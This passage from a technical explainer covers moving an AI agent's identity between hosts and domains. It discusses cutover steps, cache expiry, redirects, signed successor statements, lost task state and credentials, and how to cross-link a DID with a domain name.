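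1. Start the agent at cloud-two and test it with one invoice, while cloud-one continues to serve everyone.
2. Make both hosts accept the same logins and use the same task database.
3. Shorten the cache lifetimes, then wait for copies with the old lifetimes to expire.
4. Renew any attestation that would expire during the overlap.
5. Publish the new endpoint on the card, then update DNS records and registries that contain it.
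6. Keep cloud-one running for at least 204 hours, and until its last task has finished and its logs show no more calls.
7. Revoke the old host's credentials, and release its hostname last.

Step 4 needs more time than Rodriguez's agent:// proposal allows. Its rule is never to migrate with less than 10% of a token's lifetime left, which is 3 days for a 30-day token. Here the overlap lasts 8.5 days, so a copy of the old record could contain an expired token while the old host was still serving callers.

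During the overlap, registries should be able to hold both addresses. *Registry-Assisted Discovery for AI Agents and Workloads Without DNS Discovery Anchors* (Raskar, Sharaf and Chari, 2026) lets one name have several entries, each with a priority and a validity period, and fallbacks are marked.

If Acme is moving because somebody broke into cloud-one, it should instead revoke the old host's credentials first and accept that some calls will fail. Raskar and colleagues forbid software to keep using a revoked address, even if its cached copy has not expired. This rule works only if the software checks for revocation more often than it refreshes its copy.

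*NANDA Adaptive Resolver* (Zinky, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) proposes that clients ask a name server for an agent's endpoint when they set up a connection, instead of reading a fixed one from a card. This would remove the longest delays from the calculation, but clients could not reach the agent whenever the name server failed.

### Redirects and successor statements

When the name itself changes, Acme can leave a redirect at the old URL that sends software to the new one. The redirect takes almost no effort to set up, but it works only while Acme controls acme.example, and a stranger who takes over the domain can redirect callers anywhere. The auditor will also have no evidence of the redirect unless somebody recorded it.

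Curran and colleagues recommend a redirect after a did:webvh move, but they forbid software to follow redirects automatically when it fetches the history, because a hostile redirect carries the same risk as a hostile webhook address. The redirect would therefore help only clients that have chosen to follow redirects and that repeat every safety check at the new address.

A signed successor statement lasts longer. It would give the old name, the new name and the date, and the supplier could store it with the contract. Rodriguez's version, a token that includes the previous name, is enough when Acme gives its agent a new job under the same domain, since the same organisation signs for both names. After a change of domain, the new domain's key would sign the token, so anyone with a domain could claim to succeed Acme's agent. The old key therefore has to sign too, as it does in effect in did:webvh,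 where each log entry commits to the key that will sign the next one.

The supplier also has to check the old signature against a key that it stored before the move, because otherwise anyone who took over the lapsed domain could name any successor. Even a validly signed statement proves only that someone holding Acme's key, possibly a thief, agreed to the change.

### What the name does not carry

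A task in progress is stored on the server. If Acme moves the agent without its task database, the supplier can reach the right agent and learn that task 2041 does not exist. The webhook address for updates is lost as well, so the supplier may hear nothing more about an invoice that was waiting for the finance manager. Acme can copy the database or let the old host finish its tasks.

Credentials are tied to particular systems. The supplier's login is valid at `login.acme.example`, so after a sale the supplier would have to register with Bexley. Acme's agent may also have tokens for the supplier's delivery records. The supplier granted these tokens to Acme, so Acme should not pass them on, and the supplier should revoke them.

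An agent may remember things about its suppliers, such as which ones often send duplicate invoices. A2A has no way to transfer this memory. Acme can copy the files when it moves the agent to a new server, but in a sale the memory may contain prices that suppliers disclosed in confidence. If Bexley starts with an empty memory, the agent may make different decisions under the same name.

Reputation stays attached to the name whether or not it still applies. If the key-history identifier passes to Bexley, so does Acme's record of prompt payment, though Bexley has paid nobody yet. If Acme only changes its domain, it may have to start again with no ratings, even though the same people are running the same agent. Raskar and colleagues explicitly leave reputation and the delegation of tasks out of their design.

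### Easy to check or easy to move

A person can check acme.example against a purchase order in seconds, but not `did:plc:ewvi7nxzyoun6zhxrhs64oiz`. That identifier proves that its original keys still control it or have passed control on, but not that the keys belong to Acme. Curran and colleagues warn that a valid did:webvh history is no reason to trust the identifier's owner. A domain name is easy to check because of its link to an organisation, but that link breaks when the agent moves.

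Designers of these identifiers disagree about whether an identifier should survive the loss of its domain. In a mailing-list discussion, Manu Sporny, a co-author of the DID standard, preferred that did:webvh rely on the domain alone, so that an owner who loses the domain also loses the identifier. Sporny (2025) had met large organisations that were uneasy about any other arrangement. Richter, one of did:webvh's editors, pointed to the `portable` setting, which exists partly to satisfy IT departments that want names bound to the domain. In a reply, Sporny quoted the objection that did:webvh was meant from the start to avoid dependence on the domain.

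Several designs try to combine a lasting identifier with a domain name. A did:plc record can list a domain as an alias, but the directory does not check it. The domain therefore has to name the identifier in return, and software has to check from time to time that the two still match. The *High Assurance Verifiable Identifiers (HAVID) Bridging Specification* (Tweeddale and Carter) calls this two-way link cross-endorsement. ToIP's *DID SCID Method Specification* also suggests storing the verification data in several places, which makes it harder for an attacker to replace.

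Other organisations can also vouch for the owner. In an example from Curran and colleagues, an importer looks up a mining company's identifier and finds credentials from a company registrar, a mining authority and an auditor. The importer already knows the registrar, and it can look up the auditor and find that the London Metal Exchange accredited it. Similarly, a supplier could rely on a registrar's statement that the identifier belongs to Acme instead of on the familiar domain, if the registrar issued such statements.

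People and small firms without a usable domain need another identifier to tie their agents to. Raskar and colleagues let a registry link an agent to an email account after the owner proves control of the account. They require evidence at least as strong as the original proof to recover an entry, to stop someone from taking it over with a fake recovery request. They also forbid administrators to transfer an entry based on a brand claim or an unverified support request.

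Acme's contract could workably cite both acme.example and a key-history identifier, with each pointing to the other. If Acme moves to acmegroup.example, it can announce the new domain in the signed history. If a stranger takes over acme.example, the stranger can publish Acme's identifier there but cannot sign with its key. If a thief steals the key and changes the endpoint, the card on Acme's website will no longer match the history. In a sale, both the keys and the domain would normally change, so the supplier's software should ask a person before it sends the next invoice. Acme would have to maintain a second system, and if it updates one record but forgets the other, careful suppliers will refuse to deal with its agent even though the agent is genuine.
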